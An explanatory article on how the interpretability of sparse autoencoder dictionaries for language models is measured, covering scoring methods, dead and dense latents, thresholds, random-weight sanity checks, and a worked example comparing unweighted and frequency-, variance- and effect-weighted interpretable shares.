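# Weighting the interpretability of sparse dictionaries by firing frequency, variance explained and causal effect

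## Sparse dictionaries and how a latent is judged interpretable

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set called the dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent. Researchers train SAEs because the raw activity of a language model is hard to read, whereas many latents seem to respond to one recognisable thing. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) describes a latent in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that fires on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, in both images and text. Evaluations of SAEs often report the share of sampled latents that a person or a model can interpret. That share counts every latent equally, whether it fires on one token in a million or one in three.

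### From activation vectors to latents

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, each token has an activation vector x, a list of often a few thousand numbers. Every layer reads from and adds to a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. Researchers can fit an SAE to the residual stream or to the output of either part.

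Single neurons are poor units for interpreting a model because many respond to several unrelated things. One proposed explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that the model represents far more concepts than x has coordinates, each as its own direction. Under this hypothesis, interference stays tolerable because only a few concepts are present at once. If so, a decomposition that uses few directions per token might recover the concepts. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) note in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that a faithful, sparse and readable decomposition would be worth having even if the hypothesis is false.

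An SAE works in two steps. The encoder multiplies x by a learned matrix, adds a learned offset, and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero:

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

The output contains one number aᵢ ≥ 0 for each latent, its activation on the token. A latent fires when its activation is above zero. SAE designs differ mainly in σ. ReLU zeroes negative values, TopK keeps only the K largest, and JumpReLU zeroes everything below a threshold learned separately for each latent.

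The decoder then builds the reconstruction:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ

Here dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i and b is a fixed vector. Designers usually hold each dᵢ to length one, so aᵢ alone gives the size of the latent's contribution. Training makes the squared distance ‖x − x̂‖² small while keeping few latents active, either through a penalty or, in TopK, by construction. The training objective contains no term for interpretability, so researchers hope that sparsity will produce it and have to check afterwards.

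The remainder, x − x̂, is the error term, and it can be large. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% in the error term.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda proposed the transcoder, which is similar to the SAE, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). A transcoder has the same encoder-decoder structure, but it approximates an MLP's computation by predicting the MLP's output from its input, whereas an SAE only reconstructs the activations it is given.

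### How often latents fire

The firing frequency pᵢ of a latent is the fraction of tokens in a given corpus on which aᵢ is above zero. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Each latent adds its own frequency to that average, so

L0 = Σᵢ pᵢ

Suppose a dictionary has five latents, and over a corpus of 1,000 tokens they fire on 600, 300, 90, 10 and 0 tokens. Their frequencies are 0.6, 0.3, 0.09, 0.01 and 0. These sum to 1, so L0, the average number of active latents per token, is 1, though some tokens will have two or three active latents and others none.

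The fifth latent in the example is dead. In practice, researchers test for dead latents on a much larger corpus. Templeton and colleagues call a latent dead if it does not fire for 10 million tokens. By that standard, about 2% of the latents in their smallest dictionary were dead, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used the same criterion in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* for dictionaries trained on OpenAI's models. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents were dead. With a better initialisation and an extra training loss, 7% were dead in a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4.

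Whether a latent counts as dead also depends on the text, because its firing frequency varies with the corpus and the passage length. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Google's Gemma 2 9B over 10 million tokens of web text, cut into passages of 256 tokens. About 15% of the latents never fired. With passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training, only 5% never fired. On a corpus closer to the training data, the share was 1% even with short passages.

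Dense latents, such as the first two in the example, are at the other end. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, set the threshold at a firing frequency of 10%, as does most of the literature. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, found that dense latents made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of 131,000 latents, or fewer than 80. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, could remove every latent above 10% by adding a training penalty on high-frequency latents.

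### Scoring a single latent

An interpretability score measures how well a person or a language model can explain or predict when a single latent fires. The most direct way to get one is to show a person several texts on which the latent fires, with the active tokens marked, and ask how well a proposed description fits. Paulo and colleagues gave raters four options, ranging from an explanation unrelated to the text to one that describes the activation of the tokens. Templeton and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3 Opus, apply a similar scale from 0 to 3.

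Ratings of this kind are slow when people do them. Raters also look for the concept only in text where the latent fires, so they miss text where the concept appears but the latent doesn't fire. A latent that fired on only one in ten mentions of bridges could still get the top rating as a "bridge" latent.

Most large evaluations use language models for the whole process. An explainer model reads texts on which the latent fires and writes a short explanation. A scorer model then tries to predict the latent's behaviour on new texts from that explanation. The score therefore depends on the quality of both the latent and the explanation. Paulo and colleagues found, for instance, that explanations written only from the strongest activations were concise and specific but did not cover the weaker ones.

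In simulation, the oldest version, the scorer predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. Bills and colleagues introduced it in 2023 for single neurons. Simulation takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually run it on only a few texts, chosen to include the strongest activations, which favors explanations that are too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", where an explanation covering every use of "stop" still scored well.

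Detection asks for less. The scorer reads whole passages, some of which activate the latent and some of which do not, and says which are which. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a widely used benchmark suite for SAEs, built their interpretability score this way. For each of 1,000 latents that are not dead, the scorer sees 14 passages: ten random ones, two with the highest activations and two sampled in proportion to activation strength. As *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) writes it out, the score is the share of correct predictions,

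score = (1/M) Σₘ 1[ŷₘ = yₘ]

where yₘ is 1 if passage m activates the latent and 0 if not, and ŷₘ is the scorer's guess. The mix of passages matters for reading the number. If a latent is silent on all ten random passages, a scorer that answered "no" every time would already reach 10/14, or about 71%. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured a mean of 0.839 on one standard dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, which looks less impressive against that floor than against 50%.

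Chanin also found the score highly repeatable, with a standard deviation of only 0.004 across five runs with different random seeds. But this doesn't show that the score is valid. Chanin could test several other benchmark scores on synthetic data where the true features are known, but not this one, because it needs real text.

Detection tests whether an explanation picks out the right passages, so an explanation can score well even if it names the wrong token. It will also miss the "stop" error unless the non-activating passages contain other uses of the word, which random passages rarely do. In fuzzing, the scorer sees passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether the marks are in the right places. An explanation that identifies the token but not the context can still do well on this test, especially when the token is common. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using both methods.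 They compared the automated scores with human ratings of 81 explanations and found rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. These correlations are decent, but automated scores and human ratings can still differ a good deal on any one latent.

A latent's interpretability can also be judged without an explanation. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) uses an intruder test, in which the evaluator sees five short passages, four of which activate the latent, and has to pick out the one that doesn't. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 latents from a small model, SmolLM2 135M, and averaged 65%. Their accuracy was above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on about one in seven. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores on the same test had a rank correlation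 of 0.85 with the human scores.

This score seems to me free of wording effects, unlike the other scores, and it allows for latents whose pattern a reader can grasp but not easily put into words. However, it does not identify the pattern. The passages are also only 32 tokens long, so a latent that tracks something across a whole page may look like noise.

A larger limitation of all these methods is that they are based on when a latent fires, not on what it does. Paulo and Belrose describe explanation-based scoring as "entirely correlational", and so is their intruder test, which also uses only activations. A latent may fire on an obvious pattern while the rest of the model makes little use of it. Conversely, Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that clearly makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description, and its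 detection score is only 0.6. Sun and colleagues report dense latents that are hard to interpret from the tokens they fire on, but removing them changes how uncertain the model is about the next token.

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) states that a causal claim requires intervening on the latent and measuring what changes in the model. Some newer evaluations do this, including *From Input to Output* (2026), which gives a latent one score for what triggers it and another for the tokens it promotes. But the commonly used measures of the share of latents that are interpretable are based on firing alone.

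### Measuring a whole dictionary

The basic intervention is ablation, in which the experimenter sets a latent, a group of latents or a whole layer's output to zero or to its average value and measures how the model's predictions change. Ablating a single latent shows what it contributes, and ablating a whole layer's output provides a baseline for judging the dictionary.

Two numbers commonly describe how faithful a dictionary is. Variance explained compares the reconstruction with the true activations:

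variance explained = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average activation vector and E is the average over tokens. A dictionary that always returned x̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. (Other definitions exist, and they do not always agree.) This number concerns the activations only, and an error of a given size may matter a great deal to the model's output or hardly at all.

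Loss recovered concerns the output. Cross-entropy loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and lower is better. Let H_orig be the loss of the untouched model, H₀ the loss when the experimenter sets the layer's activations to zero, and H* the loss when the reconstruction x̂ takes the place of x. Then

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

If the loss is 2.5 for the untouched model, 10.5 with ablation and 2.9 with the reconstruction, the loss recovered is (2.9 − 10.5) / (2.5 − 10.5), or 95%.

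The percentage depends heavily on how much harm ablation does. If ablation had raised the loss only to 3.3, the same reconstruction loss of 2.9 would have counted as 50%. Ablating the residual stream is very damaging because it carries everything the earlier layers pass on, whereas one MLP adds only a small part of the total. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, therefore report the plain increase in loss, H* − H_orig. They found that this increase was consistently higher for residual-stream dictionaries than for those on MLP or attention outputs, although the unexplained variance was roughly the same.

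The percentage of loss recovered can make a dictionary's reconstruction look better than it is. Gao and colleagues' dictionary of 16 million latents recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss relative to zero ablation, but with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

Neither reconstruction quality nor recovered loss measures whether the latents are interpretable. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token could reconstruct the activations perfectly without revealing anything about the model. Interpretability scores, in turn, rate latents one at a time and don't measure how much each contributes to the reconstruction or the recovered loss. A study can thus find that most sampled latents are interpretable, and that the dictionary recovers most of the loss, without showing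 that the interpretable latents are responsible for that recovery. This leaves open whether a high fraction of interpretable latents means that most of the model's computation is interpretable.

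## Counting the fraction of interpretable latents

Most studies arrive at the share of interpretable latents in the same way. The researchers draw latents at random from a dictionary, giving each an equal chance, and leave out the dead ones. They score each remaining latent and report either the mean score or the fraction of scores above a threshold. For n latents with scores s₁ to sₙ and a threshold t, these are

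mean score = (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ

fraction interpretable = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[sᵢ ≥ t]

Each latent has weight 1/n in both formulas, so both are forms of the unweighted share. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) note that most evaluations weight latents equally by default.

### Small samples and human raters

The 2024 estimates came largely from people reading latents one at a time. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries on the attention layers of GPT-2 Small and two other models. Two of them together inspected 30 randomly drawn live latents from each dictionary. For each latent, they looked at the 20 texts that activated it most strongly, a random selection of weaker activations, and the output tokens it promoted most directly. They accepted a latent as interpretable only if they saw a clear pattern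 in all 20 top texts and in the weaker activations.

By this standard, between 60% and 97% of the sampled latents were interpretable, depending on the layer of GPT-2 Small, averaging 80% over its twelve layers. The figure for Gemma 2B was 66%. Samples of 30 latents leave wide margins of error. The 95% confidence interval runs from 41% to 77% for the worst layer and from 61% to 92% for a layer at 80%. The gap between the best and worst layers is too large to be sampling error, but a sample of this size can't distinguish a layer at 80% from one at 63%. The intervals also don't account for mistakes by the raters, which Kissane and colleagues expected in both directions.

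In the study that introduced Gated SAEs, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether the new design was as interpretable as the standard one by asking raters to judge latents without knowing which design they came from. Five raters judged 150 latents from Pythia 2.8B and seven judged 192 from Gemma 7B, in random order. (Because of a technical problem, the raters knew which Gemma latents came from attention layers.) They answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No", scored as 2, 1 and 0. Gated latents scored 0.13 points higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26 and p = 0.06. The 342 ratings were too few to settle which design was better, and the researchers concluded only that the two were at least comparable.

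Much of the same team later used this method to compare JumpReLU dictionaries with Gated and TopK ones on Gemma 2 9B. Five raters judged 405 latents, five from each of 81 dictionaries, and found the three designs about equally interpretable. The team also had a language model score 1,000 latents from each of 154 dictionaries.

Templeton and colleagues instead asked whether latents are easier to interpret than the neurons of the same model. They had Claude 3 Opus write explanations for 100 random latents and 100 random neurons from Claude 3 Sonnet, then use those explanations to predict activations on new text. The latents scored significantly higher on average. Equal weighting suits this comparison reasonably well because it concerns the typical latent and the typical neuron.

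### Larger samples in current benchmarks

The benchmarks of 2025 and 2026 have mostly replaced human raters with language models and enlarged the samples, but they still weight all latents equally. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues applied the detection score to more than 200 dictionaries. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* uses the same procedure but reports the mean over 100 latents chosen at random from those scored.

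Later studies follow the pattern closely. *DLM-Scope* (2026), which applies SAEs to language models that generate text by diffusion, scores up to 1,000 latents per dictionary over 5 million tokens. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses the SAEBench procedure to compare groups of latents within one dictionary, based on which latents stop firing when an adjective is added to a noun. It scores up to 100 latents in each group and averages their scores with equal weight. The latents that stop firing score only slightly lower than the others, and the difference is often within the error bars.

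Larger samples reduce the sampling error. With 1,000 latents, a share of 80% has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, compared with 15 or more with 30. But a precise estimate isn't always informative, and Karvonen and colleagues note that automated interpretability scores often distinguish poorly between dictionary designs.

### Which latents belong in the denominator

A dead latent has no activating text to show a rater, so evaluators have to leave it out. It is hard to decide how rarely a latent must fire to count as dead. Kissane and colleagues dropped latents that did not fire at least once in 100,000 inputs. The cutoff in *DLM-Scope* is 15 estimated activations in 5 million tokens, or 3 in a million. Templeton and colleagues used a cutoff of no firing in 10 million tokens, which is about a hundred times lower than Kissane and colleagues'.

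Many latents fire at frequencies in this range. In the dictionary of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that 30% of latents fired at most 200 times in 10 million tokens, including the 15% that never fired. Suppose that evaluators score only the other 70% and judge 80% of them interpretable. That comes to 56% of the whole dictionary. If the evaluators leave out only the latents that never fired, and none of the rare ones turn out to be interpretable, the share is 66%. The same dictionary could therefore get 80%, 66% or 56%, without any change in how the evaluators judged a single latent. (The two lower figures are worst cases, since some rare latents are probably interpretable.)

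The scoring method itself can impose a cutoff on firing frequency. The SAEBench procedure collects up to 19 activating passages per latent, and other studies use 100 or more. A latent with fewer activating passages than the method calls for can't be fully tested, even if its meaning is clear.

Filters also affect some dictionaries more than others. In a smaller dictionary of 16,000 latents for the same model, about 10% fired fewer than 200 times on the same text. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the larger dictionary had learned more latents specific to its training data. On text closer to that data, its share of rare latents fell from 30% to 15%. Comparing the two dictionaries after filtering therefore means comparing different fractions of each. In the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, 65% of the latents were dead, so even if every live latent were interpretable, they would make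 up only 35% of the dictionary.

Some recent studies do more than filter out dead latents. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trains a dictionary on activations from several layers, choosing for each token the layer that matters most to the model's prediction. It counts a latent as interpretable if the latent's activation exceeds 15 in at least four contexts. By this count, 5,319 of the dictionary's 16,384 latents are interpretable, against 2,916 for a standard TopK dictionary. But no person or model has read any of these contexts at this stage, so the count measures how many latents fire strongly and repeatedly, not how many are interpretable.

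Zeng and colleagues then had GPT-4o rate 100 latents per method from 1 to 5, chosen only from those that had passed the filter. Their method averaged 4.44 and TopK 4.15. This is fair evidence that the latents in their larger pool are at least as readable as those in the TopK pool. But the 4.44 average can't be treated as a score for their whole dictionary, because 99.8% of its latents fired at least once but the filter excluded about two thirds of them from rating.

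The choice of frequency range can matter just as much. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model that predicts protein structures, first compared latents in a high-frequency band and found that almost none were clearly interpretable. It then moved to latents between the 20th and 60th percentiles of firing frequency, which better suited its aim of studying what makes latents interpretable. Any interpretable share computed from the second sample would describe only latents in that range.

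### Where the threshold lies

A percentage also depends on how high a latent must score to count as interpretable. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, scored every latent in two dictionaries of about 32,000 latents for the small model Pythia 160M. They used detection with 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages per latent, so guessing would score 0.5. The mean score was 0.72, with a quarter of the latents below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.8.

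Three quarters of these latents count as interpretable with a threshold of 0.62, but only one quarter do with a threshold of 0.8. Both thresholds are defensible, so the same scores could be reported as "75% interpretable" or "25% interpretable". Most of the latents score in the middle, where an explanation captures something about when the latent fires but misses a good deal.

A threshold chosen for one test can't simply be applied to another either. A score of 0.72 is well above guessing on the balanced test, but on the SAEBench mix it barely exceeds the 71% that a scorer would get by always answering "no". Scores also depend on the judge. In Paulo and Belrose's intruder test, the human evaluator mostly scored latents higher than the language model did, so a smaller share of latents would tend to pass a fixed threshold with the model as judge.

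The Boltz-1 study, which also used an intruder test, shows how much two reasonable criteria can differ. One criterion in the study's code requires only that a latent's accuracy be significantly better than the 20% expected from guessing, and 61 of the 141 scored latents meet it. With 42 trials, the median number, a latent passes if the evaluator picks out the intruder a third of the time. The paper itself requires an accuracy of at least 50%. Meeting the weaker criterion shows that a latent has some detectable pattern, but falls far short of showing that a person understands it.

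Reporting the mean avoids the choice of threshold but doesn't show the spread. A mean of 0.72 could come from a dictionary where every latent scores 0.72, or from one where 44% of latents score a perfect 1 and the rest are at chance. The second dictionary would be much more useful to someone who needs a few reliable latents. Publishing the whole distribution, or at least its quartiles as Paulo and Belrose did, requires no further scoring.

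### What the unweighted share is good for

For some purposes the unweighted share is the right number. People often look up individual latents to label them, monitor them or steer the model with them. They want to know how likely a given latent is to be usable, and one that rarely fires can be as valuable to them as one that fires all the time. Templeton and colleagues, for instance, report latents related to deception, power-seeking and the production of bioweapons. Very little ordinary text is about bioweapons, so if evaluators weighted latents by firing frequency, every latent on that subject could become uninterpretable and the average would barely change.

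The unweighted share is also cheap to estimate. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing explanations for a million latents at about $200, and a uniform sample needs only a few hundred latents. The sampling error is easy to calculate, and nobody has to decide what makes one latent more important than another. If two groups agree on the filter, the test and the threshold, they can compare their dictionaries directly.

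A larger dictionary may replace one general latent with several more specific ones, as Paulo and Belrose point out. If a latent for punctuation splits into ten readable latents for different punctuation marks, the unweighted share of interpretable latents goes up, although researchers may understand little more about the model. The latents also change from one training run to the next. Paulo and Belrose's two dictionaries differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights, yet they shared just 42% of their latents. The share of interpretable latents is thus a property of a particular dictionary, and a high share doesn't mean that the dictionary has latents for most of the concepts the model uses.

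Uniform sampling also misses nearly all of the latents that fire most often. If fewer than 80 of 131,000 latents are dense, as in the JumpReLU study, a uniform sample of 100 has about a 6% chance of including any of them, and a sample of 1,000 has slightly less than an even chance. This matters little to someone browsing the dictionary, but a great deal to someone who wants to know whether the latents active on a typical token are interpretable, because the dense ones are active on so many tokens.

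### Dictionaries with partly random weights

All of these figures rest on the assumption that a high score reflects something the dictionary has learned about the model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (February 2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by training dictionaries with some of their parts fixed at random values. If the usual scores reflect real learning, these dictionaries should score much lower than normal ones.

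They built three such baselines. In the frozen-decoder version, the decoder directions kept their random starting values. In the soft-frozen version, training could move each decoder direction at most about 37 degrees from its random start (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder directions stayed random, so training could adjust only the decoder and the thresholds at which latents fire.

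Korznikov and colleagues drew 200 random live latents from each dictionary and had GPT-4o mini explain them and then predict which of 100 passages activated them, half of which did. For a normally trained dictionary on Gemma 2 2B, the mean score was 0.90. The soft-frozen version scored 0.88. With a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents still scored above 0.7. The main dictionary design in these tests was BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that selects the strongest activations across a batch of tokens. Its results on the other measures were as follows:

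| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Predicting a labelled concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

In the causal-editing test, the experimenter transfers some latent values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edit succeeds if the model outputs Japan as the country Paris is in but still outputs French as the language its people speak.

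These results are a serious problem for the interpretability score, but the score does reflect some learning, at least in the encoder. It is based only on firing, so it can't detect a nearly random decoder direction, and both decoder baselines left the encoder free to train. Freezing the encoder is a harder test of the score, and it clearly lowered the scores. Similarly, the JumpReLU study found that latents from a completely untrained dictionary scored much worse than trained ones, though still above zero.

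The soft-frozen version is also less random than its name suggests, because its decoder directions can still change considerably during training. Within the 37-degree limit, a decoder direction can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to its starting point, whereas two random directions in this model's activation space would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Across the models and layers tested, the trained dictionaries explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons with frozen versions and did significantly better at causal editing in 20 of the 30. The interpretability scores come from a single training run, so it is unclear whether the gap between 0.90 and 0.88 would persist in other runs.

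Because we don't know which features a real model represents, Korznikov and colleagues ran a second experiment in the same paper on artificial activations generated from 3,200 known features. Some of these features were thousands of times more frequent than others. All four dictionary designs explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and TopK recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the true features.

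Weighting does not fix a score that fails to separate trained dictionaries from partly random ones, because a weighted share is an average of the same scores. A latent with a nearly random decoder direction and a score of 0.9 keeps that score, and a large weight only gives it more influence. Trained and soft-frozen dictionaries may differ more in their most active latents, which a uniform sample of 200 would probably miss. Finding out would require computing the weighted share for both. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongside any new dictionary, on the same data and with several random seeds where possible, and comparing the results on each measure separately. A weighted share needs the same comparison before a high value can count as evidence that the dictionary has learned how the model works.

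## How weights change the score: formula and worked example

A weighted share is an average in which some latents count for more than others. Let sᵢ be the score of latent i, either a graded number such as its detection accuracy, or 1 for an interpretable latent and 0 for an uninterpretable one. Let wᵢ ≥ 0 be its weight. The weighted share is then

S_w = Σᵢ wᵢsᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

With equal weights this is just the unweighted share, S. Doubling every weight changes nothing, because only the ratios between weights matter.

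If the weight is firing frequency, the denominator is Σᵢ pᵢ, which equals L0. With scores of 0 and 1, the numerator is the average number of interpretable latents active on a token, so S_w is the fraction of all firings that come from interpretable latents. (This can differ a little from the average fraction per token, since tokens with many active latents contribute more firings. In a TopK dictionary, where every token has the same number of active latents, there is no difference.)

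In a 2025 research update from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues recommend reporting the frequency-weighted average beside the unweighted one. They illustrate the difference with a deliberately bad dictionary of M latents for activation vectors with N coordinates. In this dictionary, M − N latents each respond to one specific pair of adjacent tokens, and the remaining N reconstruct the activations by themselves. If M = 131,000, N = 3,500 and only the token-pair latents are interpretable, the unweighted interpretable share is 97%. But at most one token-pair latent fires on any given token, so if the other 3,500 latents fire on every token, interpretable latents account for fewer than 1 in 3,500 firings. This dictionary is easy to reject because an L0 of about 3,500 is hardly sparse, but a milder imbalance of the same kind would be harder to notice.

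Frequency weights also make the cutoff for dead latents matter much less. In the dictionary of 131,000 latents that Paulo and colleagues ran over 10 million tokens, about 15% of the latents fired between 1 and 200 times. Together they add at most 0.4 to L0. If L0 is 50, that is less than 1% of firings, so keeping or dropping them would move the frequency-weighted share by less than a percentage point. Keeping or dropping them could move the unweighted share from 80% to 66%.

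### When weighting makes a difference

The gap between the two shares has a simple form. Write w̄ for the mean weight over the n latents. The covariance of weight and score is

Cov(w, s) = (1/n) Σᵢ (wᵢ − w̄)(sᵢ − S) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢsᵢ − w̄S

Since w̄ = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ, dividing the term (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢsᵢ by w̄ gives S_w. Dividing the whole equation by w̄ therefore gives

S_w − S = Cov(w, s) / w̄

Weighting changes the interpretable share only if weight and interpretability score are correlated, however uneven the weights are. If heavily weighted latents tend to be less interpretable, as Smith and colleagues found for firing frequency, the weighted share is lower than the unweighted one.

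A weak correlation can be enough to produce a large gap. If r is the correlation between weight and score, and σ_w and σ_s are their standard deviations, the identity becomes

S_w − S = r × (σ_w / w̄) × σ_s

The middle factor measures how uneven the weights are. Firing frequencies range over several orders of magnitude, so this factor can be well above 1 and amplify a correlation that would look unimportant on a scatter plot.

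### A worked example with three groups

The dictionary below and all its numbers are invented. It has 10,000 live latents in three groups. Squared activation and output effect are averages over the tokens on which a latent fires, in arbitrary units.

| Group | Latents | Firing frequency | Interpretable | Squared activation per firing | Output effect per firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 | 0.0005 | 90% | 1 | 3 |
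| B | 960 | 0.01 | 60% | 1 | 2 |
| C | 40 | 0.30 | 25% | 4 | 0.5 |

For the unweighted share, count the interpretable latents:

9,000 × 0.90 + 960 × 0.60 + 40 × 0.25 = 8,100 + 576 + 10 = 8,686

8,686 / 10,000 = 86.9%

For the frequency-weighted share, first find each group's total frequency, which is the average number of its latents active on a token:

A: 9,000 × 0.0005 = 4.5

B: 960 × 0.01 = 9.6

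C: 40 × 0.30 = 12

These sum to an L0 of 26.1. Multiplying each total by the group's interpretable fraction gives the numerator:

4.5 × 0.90 + 9.6 × 0.60 + 12 × 0.25 = 4.05 + 5.76 + 3 = 12.81

12.81 / 26.1 = 49.1%

To weight by squared activation, multiply each group's total frequency by its squared activation per firing. The totals become 4.5 × 1 = 4.5, 9.6 × 1 = 9.6 and 12 × 4 = 48, which sum to 62.1:

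4.5 × 0.90 + 9.6 × 0.60 + 48 × 0.25 = 4.05 + 5.76 + 12 = 21.81

21.81 / 62.1 = 35.1%

When decoder directions have length one, a latent's squared activation is a natural proxy for the variance it explains. But the contributions of different latents can overlap, so they may not add up to the variance the whole dictionary explains.

For output effect, the totals are 4.5 × 3 = 13.5, 9.6 × 2 = 19.2 and 12 × 0.5 = 6, which sum to 38.7:

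13.5 × 0.90 + 19.2 × 0.60 + 6 × 0.25 = 12.15 + 11.52 + 1.5 = 25.17

25.17 / 38.7 = 65.0%

The four results differ because each weight divides the total differently among the groups:

| Weight | Group A | Group B | Group C | Interpretable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 90.0% | 9.6% | 0.4% | 86.9% |
| Firing frequency | 17.2% | 36.8% | 46.0% | 49.1% |
| Squared activation | 7.2% | 15.5% | 77.3% | 35.1% |
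| Output effect | 34.9% | 49.6% | 15.5% | 65.0% |

The covariance identity gives the same frequency-weighted score. The mean weight is 26.1 / 10,000 = 0.00261, and the covariance is 0.001281 − 0.00261 × 0.8686, or about −0.000986. Dividing the covariance by the mean weight gives −0.378, and 86.9% minus 37.8 percentage points is 49.1%. The correlation between frequency and interpretability is only about −0.15, but it has a large effect because the standard deviation of the frequencies is 7.3 times their mean.

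The 40 latents in group C have very little influence on the unweighted share, which would be 87.2% if all of them were interpretable and 86.8% if none were. The frequency-weighted share would drop from 83.6% to 37.6% between the same two cases, so a reliable weighted share depends on judging these few latents accurately.

Using group averages assumes that interpretable and uninterpretable latents in the same group fire equally often. If the 10 interpretable latents in C instead fire on 60% of tokens and the other 30 on 20%, the group's average frequency is still 0.30. But its interpretable latents contribute 6 to the numerator instead of 3, and the frequency-weighted share rises to 60.6%.

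The 65.0% share weighted by output effect assumes that group C has little effect per firing. If that effect were 4 instead of 0.5, the share would be 44.2%. Neither firing frequency nor activation strength determines how much the rest of the model uses a latent, so researchers have to measure the effect separately.

### Splitting one latent into several

A larger dictionary can raise the unweighted share just by splitting a readable latent, as in the earlier punctuation example. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows mathematically that an idealised dictionary keeps refining its categories as it widens, until every distinct direction in the data has its own latent. So a subject has no natural number of latents. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, cite an earlier finding that when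 a dictionary doubles in size, only a third of the larger dictionary's latents represent new concepts.

Suppose that ten latents replace one latent of frequency p. They never fire together, and between them they cover exactly the same tokens. Every token that activated the old latent now activates exactly one of the new ones, so

p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₀ = p

The unweighted count goes from one to ten, but the summed frequency does not change. If the ten latents also have the same score as the old one, the frequency-weighted share stays the same. So do the shares weighted by squared activation and output effect, provided that the new latents contribute as much on each token as the old one did.

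In the invented dictionary, splitting each of the 576 interpretable latents in group B this way would raise the total to 15,184 latents, 13,870 of them interpretable. The unweighted share would rise from 86.9% to 91.3%, although the same tokens would have interpretable latents. The frequency-weighted share would stay at 49.1%.

Uninterpretable latents can split as well. Smith and colleagues tried to remove dense latents by adding a penalty on squared firing frequency, but warn that this may only divide a dense latent into several rarer ones that are no easier to interpret. The standard L0 penalty depends only on the average frequency, so such a split doesn't change it. The split does lower the squared penalty, because one latent with a frequency of 0.3 contributes 0.3² = 0.09, whereas ten with a frequency of 0.03 contribute 10 × 0.03² = 0.009. A histogram of firing frequencies would then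 show no dense latents, but the frequency-weighted share would be as low as before.

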